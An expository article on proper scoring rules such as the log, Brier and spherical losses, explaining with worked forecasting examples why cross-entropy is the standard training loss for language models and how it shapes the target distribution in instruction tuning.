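# Proper Scoring Rules as Training Losses in Instruction Tuning and Alignment

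## What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome that occurred. Meteorologists, for example, have used scoring rules to check forecasts of rain. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by stating the probability she believes. The same mathematics applies to training language models, which produce probabilities for the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which is high when those probabilities fit the data badly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of a proper scoring rule.

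Take a forecaster who believes, after a look at her charts, that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. She has to publish some number r as the probability of rain, and her employer will grade it the day after. Grades here are losses, so lower is better. Her employer might use any of these rules:

- The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened: −ln r if it rains, −ln(1 − r) if it stays dry.
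- The Brier loss is the squared distance between her probability and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0: (1 − r)² if it rains, r² if it stays dry.
- The linear loss is one minus the probability she gave to what happened: 1 − r if it rains, r if it stays dry.

She cannot know tonight which loss she will get, but she can work out what to expect by weighting the two cases with her own belief. If she reports 0.7 under the Brier loss, she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The same sum for the other reports and rules gives this:

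| Report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The forecaster minimizes her expected log loss and Brier loss by reporting her true belief, a 0.7 probability of rain. Under the linear loss, she does best by reporting that rain is certain, which she does not believe. If she reports a probability r, her expected linear loss is 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls steadily as r rises and is lowest at r = 1. Any belief above one half makes 1 the best report, and any belief below one half makes 0 the best report. Her expected Brier loss is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is lowest at r = 0.7. Her expected log loss is also lowest there, but it rises much more steeply near certainty. A report of 0.99 gives an expected log loss of 1.39, and a report of 1 gives an infinite one, because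 she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it won't rain.

The linear loss is improper, even though it decreases as a forecaster puts more probability on the true outcome. With several possible outcomes, the best report under this loss puts all the probability on the most likely one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, acknowledge the linear score's intuitive appeal but show that it is also improper for continuous quantities. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a forecaster who knows this gets a better expected linear score by reporting a uniform distribution over a narrow interval around the mean than by reporting the true distribution.

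### Definitions

Write q for the distribution that the forecaster states, y for the outcome, and p for the distribution that the outcome follows. A scoring rule L assigns a loss L(q, y) to each pair of statement and outcome. The expected loss of stating q when outcomes follow p is the average over outcomes, each with its probability as the weight:

L(q; p) = Σ p(y) L(q, y)

The rule is proper if L(p; p) ≤ L(q; p) for all p and q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Gneiting and Raftery give the same definition for rewards, with the inequality reversed.

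A proper scoring rule must make honest reporting optimal for every value of p, the forecaster's true probability of rain. Under the linear loss, honesty is optimal for a forecaster who is certain of rain or certain of a dry day, but not for nearly everyone in between. One such failure is enough to make the rule improper.

Properness is a weak property unless it is strict. Border points out in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper, since every report earns the same score and none can beat the honest one. A more useful example is the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the outcome that the forecaster called most likely occurs and 1 if it does not. Its average over many cases is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Our forecaster expects a zero-one loss of 0.3 if she reports her true belief, 0.7, but also if she reports 0.51 or 1.0. No report has a lower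 expected loss than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but it gives her no reason to prefer honesty. Someone who picks forecasters by accuracy alone therefore learns which side of one half their beliefs fall on and very little about how strong those beliefs are.

The definition assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score, as Border notes. Economists call this risk neutrality. A person with a bonus at stake may not be risk-neutral, but the assumption is more plausible for a model in training, because the optimiser minimises an average loss and doesn't penalise variance separately unless someone designs it to.

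Some changes to a rule leave the best report where it was. Adding a constant does, and so does multiplying by a positive number, which is why the base of the logarithm in the log loss makes no difference. Other changes that look just as innocent do not. Weather services like to report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's loss with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the local average. Suppose the employer divides the forecaster's Brier loss by the loss of a reference that always says 0.3. On a rainy day the reference loses 0.49 and on a dry day only 0.09, so the division makes her dry-day errors count more than five times as heavily as her rainy-day errors. With a belief of 0.7 she now minimises

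0.7 × (1 − r)² / 0.49 + 0.3 × r² / 0.09

and the minimum is at r = 0.3. Honesty would cost her 1.76 in expectation, and parroting the reference costs 1.00. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the rule inside them is proper. They add that, according to the meteorologist Allan Murphy's work of 1973, the gain from such hedging under the Brier skill score shrinks towards nothing as the number of independent forecasts grows. The single forecast above is the worst case.

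### The cross-entropy identity

The table suggests that the log loss is strictly proper, but a table covers three reports and one belief. The general proof takes a few lines. The expected log loss of stating q when outcomes follow p is the cross-entropy, and because ln q(y) = ln p(y) − ln[p(y)/q(y)], it splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It does not depend on q, so the choice of report does not affect it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. If this term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, the log loss is strictly proper.

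That follows from a fact about logarithms: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q(y)/p(y) and sum over the outcomes to which p gives some probability:

Σ p(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. (If q gives no probability to an outcome that can occur, the divergence is infinite, so the bound still holds.) The divergence is zero only if q(y) equals p(y) at every outcome in the sum. Those probabilities add up to one, so q gives zero probability to all other outcomes, and therefore q = p.

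In the forecaster's case the entropy is 0.611. A report of 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.082, which gives the 0.693 in the table, and a report of 0.99 adds 0.78. In the Brier loss, 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², the entropy is 0.21, which her report cannot change, and the divergence is the squared distance, which is the loss added by misreporting. All proper rules split this way, each with its own entropy and divergence.

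Even a perfect forecaster has a loss equal to the entropy, which can be high if the weather is erratic. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Similarly, if two language models are tested on different texts, the one with the lower cross-entropy may simply have had the more predictable text. On the same text, the entropy cancels, and the expected difference between the models' losses equals the difference between their divergences.

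In practice, the person fitting a model doesn't know the true distribution p. She has a sample of outcomes and adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on that sample. Gneiting and Raftery describe this as a general method of estimation in which, if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, the fitted parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows. This assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces p.

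### Calibration and the early history

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p occur a fraction p of the time. If she gives a 0.7 probability of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates how often it rained at different forecast probabilities, using 85 forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but the forecasts were not well calibrated. Even when the stated probability was 0.8 or above, it rained at most half the time.

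Calibration alone does not make a forecaster good. Brier also scored ten individual forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times. Someone who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which gave different probabilities on different days, scored 0.19. (Brier summed the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the Brier loss defined above.) The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is how concentrated the stated distributions are. A proper rule accounts for both calibration and sharpness in a single number.

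Border traces probability forecasting to W. E. Cooke, who began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. In 1950 Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters found it easier to study the verification system than the weather, and he proposed a score meant to leave them nothing to gain by doing so. He showed that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency. Border finds his argument hard to follow as a proof that strictly proper rules exist, and credits the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the log score in 1952, with showing that they do. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy characterised all proper rules for a finite set of outcomes, but did not print a proof. The word "proper" apparently comes from Robert Winkler and Murphy in 1968. In 1971 Leonard Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of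 subjective probability, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's article with the complete characterisation.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number z(v) for each entry v in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

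q(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to one, so the model issues a complete probability forecast at every position in the text. To write something, a program typically draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. In training on existing text no drawing is necessary, because the next token is already there on the page. That token is the outcome y, and the log loss at that position is −ln q(y). Since the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, the infinite loss in the table cannot occur, although very large ones can.

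When a model is trained, p is the distribution of the next token in the training data rather than the forecaster's belief, and it may differ from the truth about the world. For example, among training texts that name a city after "The capital of Australia is", 80 percent might continue with Canberra and 20 percent with Sydney. If each city is a single token, the log loss and the Brier loss both have their minimum at 0.8 and 0.2, so a model that fits the data perfectly would give the wrong answer one time in five when sampled. The distribution that minimizes a training loss is its target distribution. The linear loss has a target distribution that puts all the probability on Canberra, which happens to be what a user would want. Properness guarantees that a loss is minimized at p, but not that p is worth estimating. Some researchers have tried linear losses in fine-tuning for this sort of reason.

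Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and what counts as the outcome changes between them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, continues this prediction on a smaller set of prompts paired with desired responses. Next comes learning from comparisons, in which a judge, often a person, picks one of two responses to the same prompt. The outcome is now the pick, and training estimates a preference probability, the chance that the judge picks one response over the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure gives each response a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable. There is in general no observed token against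 which to grade the model's probabilities, so a scoring rule enters only if someone puts one into the reward, for instance by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right and grading that probability once the answer has been checked. Developers mix and repeat the later stages, and the order varies.

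## Why the log loss is the standard choice

The log loss is strictly proper, but so are the Brier loss and infinitely many other rules, so properness alone does not explain why developers nearly always choose the log loss for language models. They choose it mainly because it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred, which is easy to compute, and because its gradient stays large when a model is confidently wrong. However, a single very small probability can dominate the average loss.

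### Savage's representation

For a fixed report r, the forecaster's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the true probability of rain, p, because it weights her rainy-day and dry-day losses by p and 1 − p. Each report has its own line. If the rule is proper, the lowest line at any p is the one for the honest report, r = p. The entropy H(p) is the height of that line at p, so the graph of H follows the lowest line at each point. The graph is therefore concave, bending downwards like an arch, and the line for each report r touches it at p = r, where the report is true.

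Conversely, any arch above the interval from 0 to 1 defines a proper rule. The loss for stating r is the height of the arch's tangent at r, measured at p = 1 if it rains and at p = 0 if it stays dry. No tangent passes below the arch, so no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if the arch has no straight stretches. Savage's representation theorem states that every proper rule arises in this way, apart from some irregular ones with infinite losses. Gneiting and Raftery prove it for any finite number of outcomes. They use rewards instead of losses, which turns the arch upside down, so in their version every proper rule comes from a convex function.

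The Brier loss for rain comes from the arch r(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the tangent is flat and 0.25 high, so a report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the chance of rain. At p = 0.7 the arch is 0.21 high, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.5 adds 0.04 to the expected loss. This gap between a tangent and a smooth curve of this kind is called a Bregman divergence. The arch for the zero-one loss consists of two straight slopes that meet at one half. All reports above one half share a tangent, which is why 0.51 and 1.0 did as well as 0.7.

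With more outcomes, H depends on the whole distribution q, and the tangent line becomes a plane. Write h(v) for the derivative of H with respect to q(v). The loss is then

L(q, y) = H(q) + h(y) − Σ q(v) h(v)

and the Bregman divergence, which is the cost of stating q when outcomes follow p, is

D(p, q) = H(q) − H(p) + Σ [p(v) − q(v)] h(v)

We can get a proper rule by choosing a concave H and differentiating it. The table shows this for three well-known rules, where ‖q‖ = √(Σ q(v)²) is the length of q as a vector.

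| Rule | H(q) | h(v) | L(q, y) | D(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −Σ q(v) ln q(v) | −ln q(v) − 1 | −ln q(y) | Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)] |
| Brier | 1 − Σ q(v)² | −2q(v) | 1 − 2q(y) + Σ q(v)² | Σ [p(v) − q(v)]² |
| Spherical | 1 − ‖q‖ | −q(v)/‖q‖ | 1 − q(y)/‖q‖ | ‖p‖ − Σ p(v)q(v)/‖q‖ |

For the log loss, Σ q(v) h(v) equals H(q) − 1. Putting this into the formula cancels everything except −ln q(y). For the Brier loss, the same sum is −2Σ q(v)², and what remains is the squared distance between q and the outcome, coded as 1 for y and 0 for everything else. (With two outcomes this is double the Brier loss for rain, like Brier's own figures.)

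The spherical score comes from psychology in the 1960s. Its expected loss falls as the angle between the vectors q and p narrows. Two distributions that point in the same direction are equal, because both add up to one, so the expected loss is lowest only when q equals p. Our forecaster would expect a spherical loss of 0.238 from stating 0.7, 0.293 from stating 0.5 and 0.300 from stating 1.0.

### Weight functions

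For two outcomes, another form of the same theorem shows where on the scale from 0 to 1 each rule is strict. Imagine a farmer who covers his hay whenever the forecast probability of rain exceeds some threshold c. Covering it needlessly costs him c, and leaving it out in the rain costs him 1 − c. With these costs, covering the hay is the better choice exactly when the true probability of rain is above c. Other farmers have other thresholds. According to a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989, a proper rule for two outcomes (under mild continuity conditions) is a weighted total of the farmers' costs, plus constants that do not depend on the report:

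loss if it rains = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds c from r to 1

loss if it stays dry = ∫ c w(c) dc, over thresholds c from 0 to r

If it rains after a forecast of r, farmers with thresholds above r suffer losses because they left their hay out. The weight w(c) is minus the second derivative of H at c, so it is large where the graph of H bends sharply.

The Brier loss has a weight of 2 at every threshold c. The log loss has a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which is 4 at c = 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. The zero-one loss has all its weight at c = 0.5.

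Suppose the forecaster's report is one percentage point too low. Under the Brier loss, this error raises her expected loss by 0.0001, whatever the true probability. Under the log loss, it raises her expected loss by 0.0002 if she reports 0.50 when the true probability is 0.51, but by 0.016, about eighty times as much, if she reports 0.001 when the true probability is 0.011. The log loss therefore suits forecasts whose users care about the difference between rare and very rare events. In language modelling, nearly every token in the vocabulary is improbable at any given position, so most of a model's probabilities lie in the region where the two rules differ most.

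### The locality theorem

A scoring rule is local if the loss depends on q only through q(y), the probability of what occurred. The log loss is local. The Brier and spherical losses are not, because they also depend on how the forecaster divided the rest of her probability among the outcomes that did not occur. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule has the form

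L(q, y) = −a ln q(y) + b(y)

where a is a non-negative constant and b(y) does not depend on the forecast. With three or more outcomes, the log loss is thus the only strictly proper local rule, up to changes that make no difference to the best report. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with a proof for finite sets of outcomes in 1966. They assumed that the loss is a differentiable function of the probability, and McCutcheon shows that the result holds without that assumption.

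The differentiable case needs only a short proof. Suppose the loss is f(q(y)), and take a true distribution p that gives every outcome some probability. Properness requires that q = p minimise Σ p(v) f(q(v)) among all q that add up to one. At such a minimum, the derivatives with respect to the different q(v) must all equal the same number λ, the Lagrange multiplier. If they differed, moving a little probability from one outcome to another would lower the expected loss. So at q = p,

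p(v) f′(p(v)) = λ for every outcome v

If two probabilities x and x′ add up to less than one, then with three or more outcomes some distribution contains both and gives the remainder to the other outcomes, so x f′(x) = x′ f′(x′). If they add up to one or more, some third probability y is small enough that x + y and x′ + y are both less than one, so x f′(x) = y f′(y) = x′ f′(x′). Therefore x f′(x) is the same constant, −a, for every x between 0 and 1. This gives f′(x) = −a/x, and integrating gives f(x) = −a ln x + b.

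With two outcomes the proof fails, because x always occurs with 1 − x. The condition is then just x f′(x) = (1 − x) f′(1 − x), which many functions meet. For example, the Brier loss has f(x) = (1 − x)², so both sides equal −2x(1 − x).

McCutcheon argues that a good rule should be local, using an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier loss is still higher than Beatrice's, at 0.140 against 0.135, because of how she split the probability of tails between the die results.

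A non-local rule can give a better score to the forecaster who assigned less probability to the true outcome, as Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. If the first of three outcomes occurs, a forecast of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has a Brier loss of 0.32, while a forecast of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has a lower loss of 0.30. Such reversals may matter little in practice. Bickel examined five years of a multiple-choice exam at Stanford on which 1,030 students stated a probability for each of four answers. The log and Brier rules ranked the students almost identically on the exam as a whole, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

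Meteorologists have a different objection to locality. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, they want to give some credit to a forecaster who put most of her probability on 19, and a local rule cannot. The same objection applies to text. If the next word is "sofa", the log loss is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "couch" or on "banana".

For whole texts, however, locality makes a loss practical to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. The Brier loss of a whole text includes the sum of the squared probabilities of all of them, which no computer can add up term by term. The log loss requires only the probability of the text that occurred, which a language model computes as a product of 100 token probabilities. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring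 Rules*, give this as the main reason why only the log loss is widely used for language generation.

The Brier loss would not be useful for whole texts even if its sum could be computed exactly. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.3, it gives the text a probability of about 10^−52. Making the text a thousand times more probable would leave its Brier loss almost unchanged but would lower its log loss by 6.9.

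The argument from locality is much weaker at a single position in the text. The softmax already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so summing the squares of those probabilities takes little extra computation. Shao and colleagues use this to train language models with Brier and spherical losses applied to each token.

The log loss also has a long history in statistics. Minimising its average over a data set is the same as choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, attribute the method's success largely to two features: it gives explicit formulas for many standard models, and under mild conditions it is asymptotically optimal, which means roughly that no other method makes better use of a large sample. Large neural networks have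 no explicit formula for their best parameters, and the optimality result assumes that the model can reproduce the true distribution. Even so, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, still describe maximum likelihood as the typical way to pretrain a language model.

### The gradient through a softmax

The log loss also works well with the softmax. Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter of the network and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The parameters affect the loss only through the numbers z(v) that enter the softmax, so the derivatives with respect to these numbers show how strongly one example pushes each token's probability up or down. Written in terms of z, the log loss is

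−ln q(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(u))

The derivative of −z(y) with respect to z(v) is −1 if v is the token that occurred and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the other term is exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), which is q(v). Together they give

∂L/∂z(v) = q(v) − 1 if v = y, and q(v) otherwise

The gradient of the log loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus its outcome, which is 1 if the token occurred and 0 if it didn't. A training step therefore raises the logit of the token that occurred in proportion to 1 − q(y), where q(y) is that token's predicted probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own predicted probability.

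The average derivative over outcomes that follow p is q(v) − p(v), which is zero for every token only if q = p. In the example of Australia's capital, if the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8, the derivative for Canberra is −0.2 on each text that names Canberra and +0.8 on each text that names Sydney. These average to zero because 80 percent of the texts name Canberra.

The Brier loss takes one more step, because a change in z(v) shifts every probability: q(v) rises at the rate q(v)(1 − q(v)), and every other q(u) falls at the rate q(u)q(v). Applying the chain rule to 1 − 2q(y) + Σ q(v)² and collecting terms gives, for the token that occurred,

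∂L/∂z(y) = −2 q(y) L(q, y)

The factor q(y) makes this derivative tiny when the model gave the token a tiny probability. The Brier loss of a single token is at most 2, so it cannot offset that factor. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the table shows the size of the upward push on the token that occurred.

| Probability of the token that occurred | Push under the log loss | Push under the Brier loss |
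|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.324 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 |

When the model gives the token that occurs a probability of 0.001, it is confident and wrong, and the gradient of the log loss is 250 times as large as that of the Brier loss. Suppose training adjusted the two numbers directly, in steps of one tenth of the gradient, and the same token kept occurring. Raising its probability from 0.001 to one half would take about 40 steps under the log loss and nearly 1,300 under the Brier loss. These counts are only a rough guide, because real networks share parameters among all predictions and practical optimisers rescale their steps.

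The difference between the log loss and the Brier score matters most at the start of pretraining, when a model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each has a probability of about 0.00002, and the gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of about 0.00004 under the Brier score, compared with almost 1 under the log loss. Instruction tuning starts from a base model that already gives most tokens in a good response a reasonable probability, so a bounded loss is more likely to work there.

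### The objection to unbounded losses

The usual criticism of the log loss is that it is unbounded and very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster lowers her probability for an event from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the event occurs. Her log loss rises from 6.91 to 9.21, while her Brier loss rises only from 0.9980 to 0.9998. If she lowers the probability further, to 0.00001, her log loss rises by another 2.30 and her Brier loss by only 0.0002.

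In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) regarded this as a reason not to use the log loss. He called a rule hypersensitive if two distributions can be arbitrarily close while the expected loss from stating one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.01 and a forecaster states 10^−100, she is off by one percentage point. This error raises her expected loss by 0.0001 under the Brier loss and by 2.25 under the log loss, where the increase grows without limit as her stated probability shrinks further. Selten argued that people seldom have good grounds for choosing 10^−5 over 10^−10, so a comparison between two theories should not depend on such a choice.

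He also wanted the penalty for misreporting to be symmetric, so that stating q when p is true raises the expected loss as much as stating p when q is true. The Brier loss has this property. Under the log loss, stating 0.001 when the true probability is 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.37, while stating 0.1 when the true probability is 0.001 raises it by only 0.10.

McCutcheon replies that the losses are manageable in practice. If an outcome with a stated probability of one in a trillion occurs, the loss is only about 40 bits, or 27.6 in the natural logarithms used here. The loss is infinite only if the stated probability is exactly zero, and someone who really believed that number would keep betting against the event however often it happened. McCutcheon also notes that tiny probabilities hardly affect the expected loss if the outcome really is rare. If a coin lands on its edge once in a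 million tosses, a forecaster who puts the chance at one in ten billion adds less than 0.00001 to her expected loss per toss.

This reply is persuasive for well-chosen forecasts, but less so when the data contain errors. One corrupted token with a probability of one in a trillion adds as much to a model's total test loss as forty tokens with a probability of one half. In training the effect is milder, because the derivative with respect to each z(v) never exceeds 1 in size, however large the loss. For the corrupted token, the derivative is still close to that maximum, whereas under the Brier loss it would be close to zero. Both rules treat a corrupted token the same way as a correct one to which the model wrongly gave almost no probability.

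The severity of the log loss is useful when the data are reliable and small probabilities matter. If a flood has a probability of 0.01 and a forecaster says 0.0001, an insurer who trusts her will set aside a hundredth of the money needed. Her error raises her expected log loss by 0.036 and her expected Brier loss by 0.0001.

Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible labels in which the target distribution gives 0.901 to the correct label and 0.001 to each of the others. Developers sometimes train towards such a target to discourage overconfidence. A model that puts all its probability on the correct label has an infinite expected log loss, but its expected Brier loss is only 0.01 above the minimum and its expected spherical loss only about 0.00005 above. The Brier and spherical losses are strictly proper, but they penalize this difference from the target very little. Shao and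 colleagues found that models trained with them could largely fail to learn the small probabilities, and they added a log term for any label whose probability fell below its target.

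## How cross-entropy is used in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning applies log loss to each token of a demonstrated response, and these losses add up to the log loss of the whole response. The target distribution is therefore the mix of answers that the demonstrators (the people or systems that supplied the responses) give to each prompt. Some common training choices preserve this target, but others change it, and dividing each response's loss by its length can change it greatly.

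### One training example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstrated response is "Canberra." Suppose also that the response has three tokens: the city's name, the full stop and a marker that ends the turn. The training program passes the prompt and response through the model together and records the probability the model assigns to each response token, given all the text before it.

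| Response token | Text before it | Model's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | the prompt | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| full stop | the prompt and "Canberra" | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| end marker | the prompt and "Canberra." | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The three losses add up to 1.02. At every position, the model receives the true preceding tokens. Even if it would have started with "Sydney", it next predicts what follows "Canberra". Practitioners call this teacher forcing. It lets the program compute all the losses in one pass, because the preceding tokens are already known.

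Training then adjusts the model to lower the sum. For simplicity, suppose each step subtracts one tenth of the gradient directly from the softmax inputs. Suppose also that the other candidates for the first token are "Sydney" at 0.3 and "The" at 0.2. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, so the step adds 0.05 to the input for "Canberra" and subtracts 0.03 from "Sydney" and 0.02 from "The". The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If the other two positions each have a single alternative token, applying the same rule at all three positions lowers the total loss from 1.02 to 0.97.

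In practice, a training step combines many examples. Each step for the language model Mellum 2 covered 64 long sequences, with about 8.4 million tokens in total, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI used cross-entropy in 2022 for the first stage of InstructGPT. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the loss in a form that is still common, as a sum of the log losses of all tokens, with a weight of 1 for response tokens and 0 for the rest.

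### The demonstrators' distribution

Write x for the prompt and y for a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ. By the chain rule of probability, the model's probability for the whole response is

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, the chance that the model writes exactly "Canberra." and stops. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

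−ln q(y | x) = −ln q(y₁ | x) − ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The right side is the training loss, and −ln 0.36 is 1.02. The log loss is strictly proper for whole responses, just as it is for rain, so for each prompt x its expected value is lowest when q(y | x) equals p(y | x), the frequency with which the demonstrators answer x with y. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) derives the same target from the cross-entropy identity.

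Shao and colleagues reach the same target by starting from individual tokens. If each token is scored with a strictly proper rule, the expected loss is lowest when the model's token probabilities match the demonstrators' after every possible beginning of a response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it matches too. This argument also covers the Brier and spherical losses, but only the log loss has token losses that add up to the same loss applied to the whole response.

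Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, 60 percent of demonstrators answer "Canberra.", 30 percent write a full sentence about the city and 10 percent answer "Sydney." The target distribution has the same three shares, so a model that matched it would answer like a demonstrator picked at random rather than the best one. Demonstrators can also be models. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained on data sets including one of about a thousand examples, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and another of 52,000 responses written by an OpenAI model.

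Most data sets contain a given prompt only once, so the frequency p(y | x) refers to how often the same sources would give the answer y if someone asked them x repeatedly. A model gets the lowest loss on the data set itself by giving each listed response a probability of one, but this does not determine whether training ends near p instead.

### Masking

Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a program that tokenizes everything before the assistant's turn, counts those tokens, and labels their positions −100, which makes the loss function skip them. The skipped text stays in the context, so the model still bases its predictions on it.

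When a model uses tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, the conversation also contains the tools' output. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains models to solve physics problems with tools, leaves this output out of the loss, as does *MIRA* (2026), a study of how to select training data. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with 314 billion parameters, likewise computes the loss only on tokens in the assistant's responses.

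The loss mask determines whose behaviour the model learns. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses the same procedure to train a simulated user, by computing the loss on the users' turns of real conversations instead of the assistant's. It also includes the end-of-turn marker in the loss, so that the model learns when to stop.

In a conversation with several turns, developers can compute the loss on all of the assistant's turns or only the last. The version of Mellum 2 that answers directly is trained on every assistant turn, while the version that writes out its reasoning first is trained only on the last turn and its reasoning. For the reasoning version, the developers make up for the lost turns by splitting each conversation into as many as five examples that end at successive turns. In both versions, the target for each turn is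 the way the demonstrators reply to the conversation so far.

If the prompt's tokens count as well, the loss for an example is

−ln q(x) − ln q(y | x)

The first term concerns which prompts users write, and the second concerns how demonstrators respond. A sufficiently flexible model can minimise both at once, so including the prompt term does not change the target for responses. It may still change the trained model, because the same parameters predict both prompts and responses and the data are limited. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including both terms in the loss. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this helped only when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples.

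Chatterjee and colleagues also tried weights between 0 and 1 for each kind of token. They trained five models on three data sets with 35 combinations of weights, for a total of 525 runs. The usual weights, 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for response tokens, did not have the best average score across five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and data set. The best weights beat them by 6.55 percent on average. However, the researchers chose the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, and the best of 35 settings would look better than any fixed one by chance alone. The gain was under 3 percent in most pairings, but in six it was over 10 percent, which is probably too much to be chance. Some developers have adopted the idea. For example, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), on a small Turkish model, gives prompt tokens a weight of 0.2.

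### Weighted responses

Weights on whole responses are different, because they can favour one answer to a prompt over another. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss of each response by w(y). For a given prompt, the expected loss becomes

−Σ p(y) w(y) ln q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Let W be the sum of the products p(y)w(y). Dividing each product by W gives a probability distribution, and the expected loss is W times the cross-entropy of q under that distribution. Its minimum is therefore at

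q(y) = p(y) w(y) / W

The target is proportional to the weight times the data frequency. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives this result for proper scoring rules in general and credits it to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011).

If all answers to a prompt have the same weight, the weight does not change which distribution over answers minimizes the loss. A developer can therefore give hard prompts more weight than easy ones without changing how the model should answer either. Similarly, weighting a token within a response leaves that minimizing distribution unchanged if the weight depends only on the text before the token, but changes it if the weight depends on the token itself or on later text.

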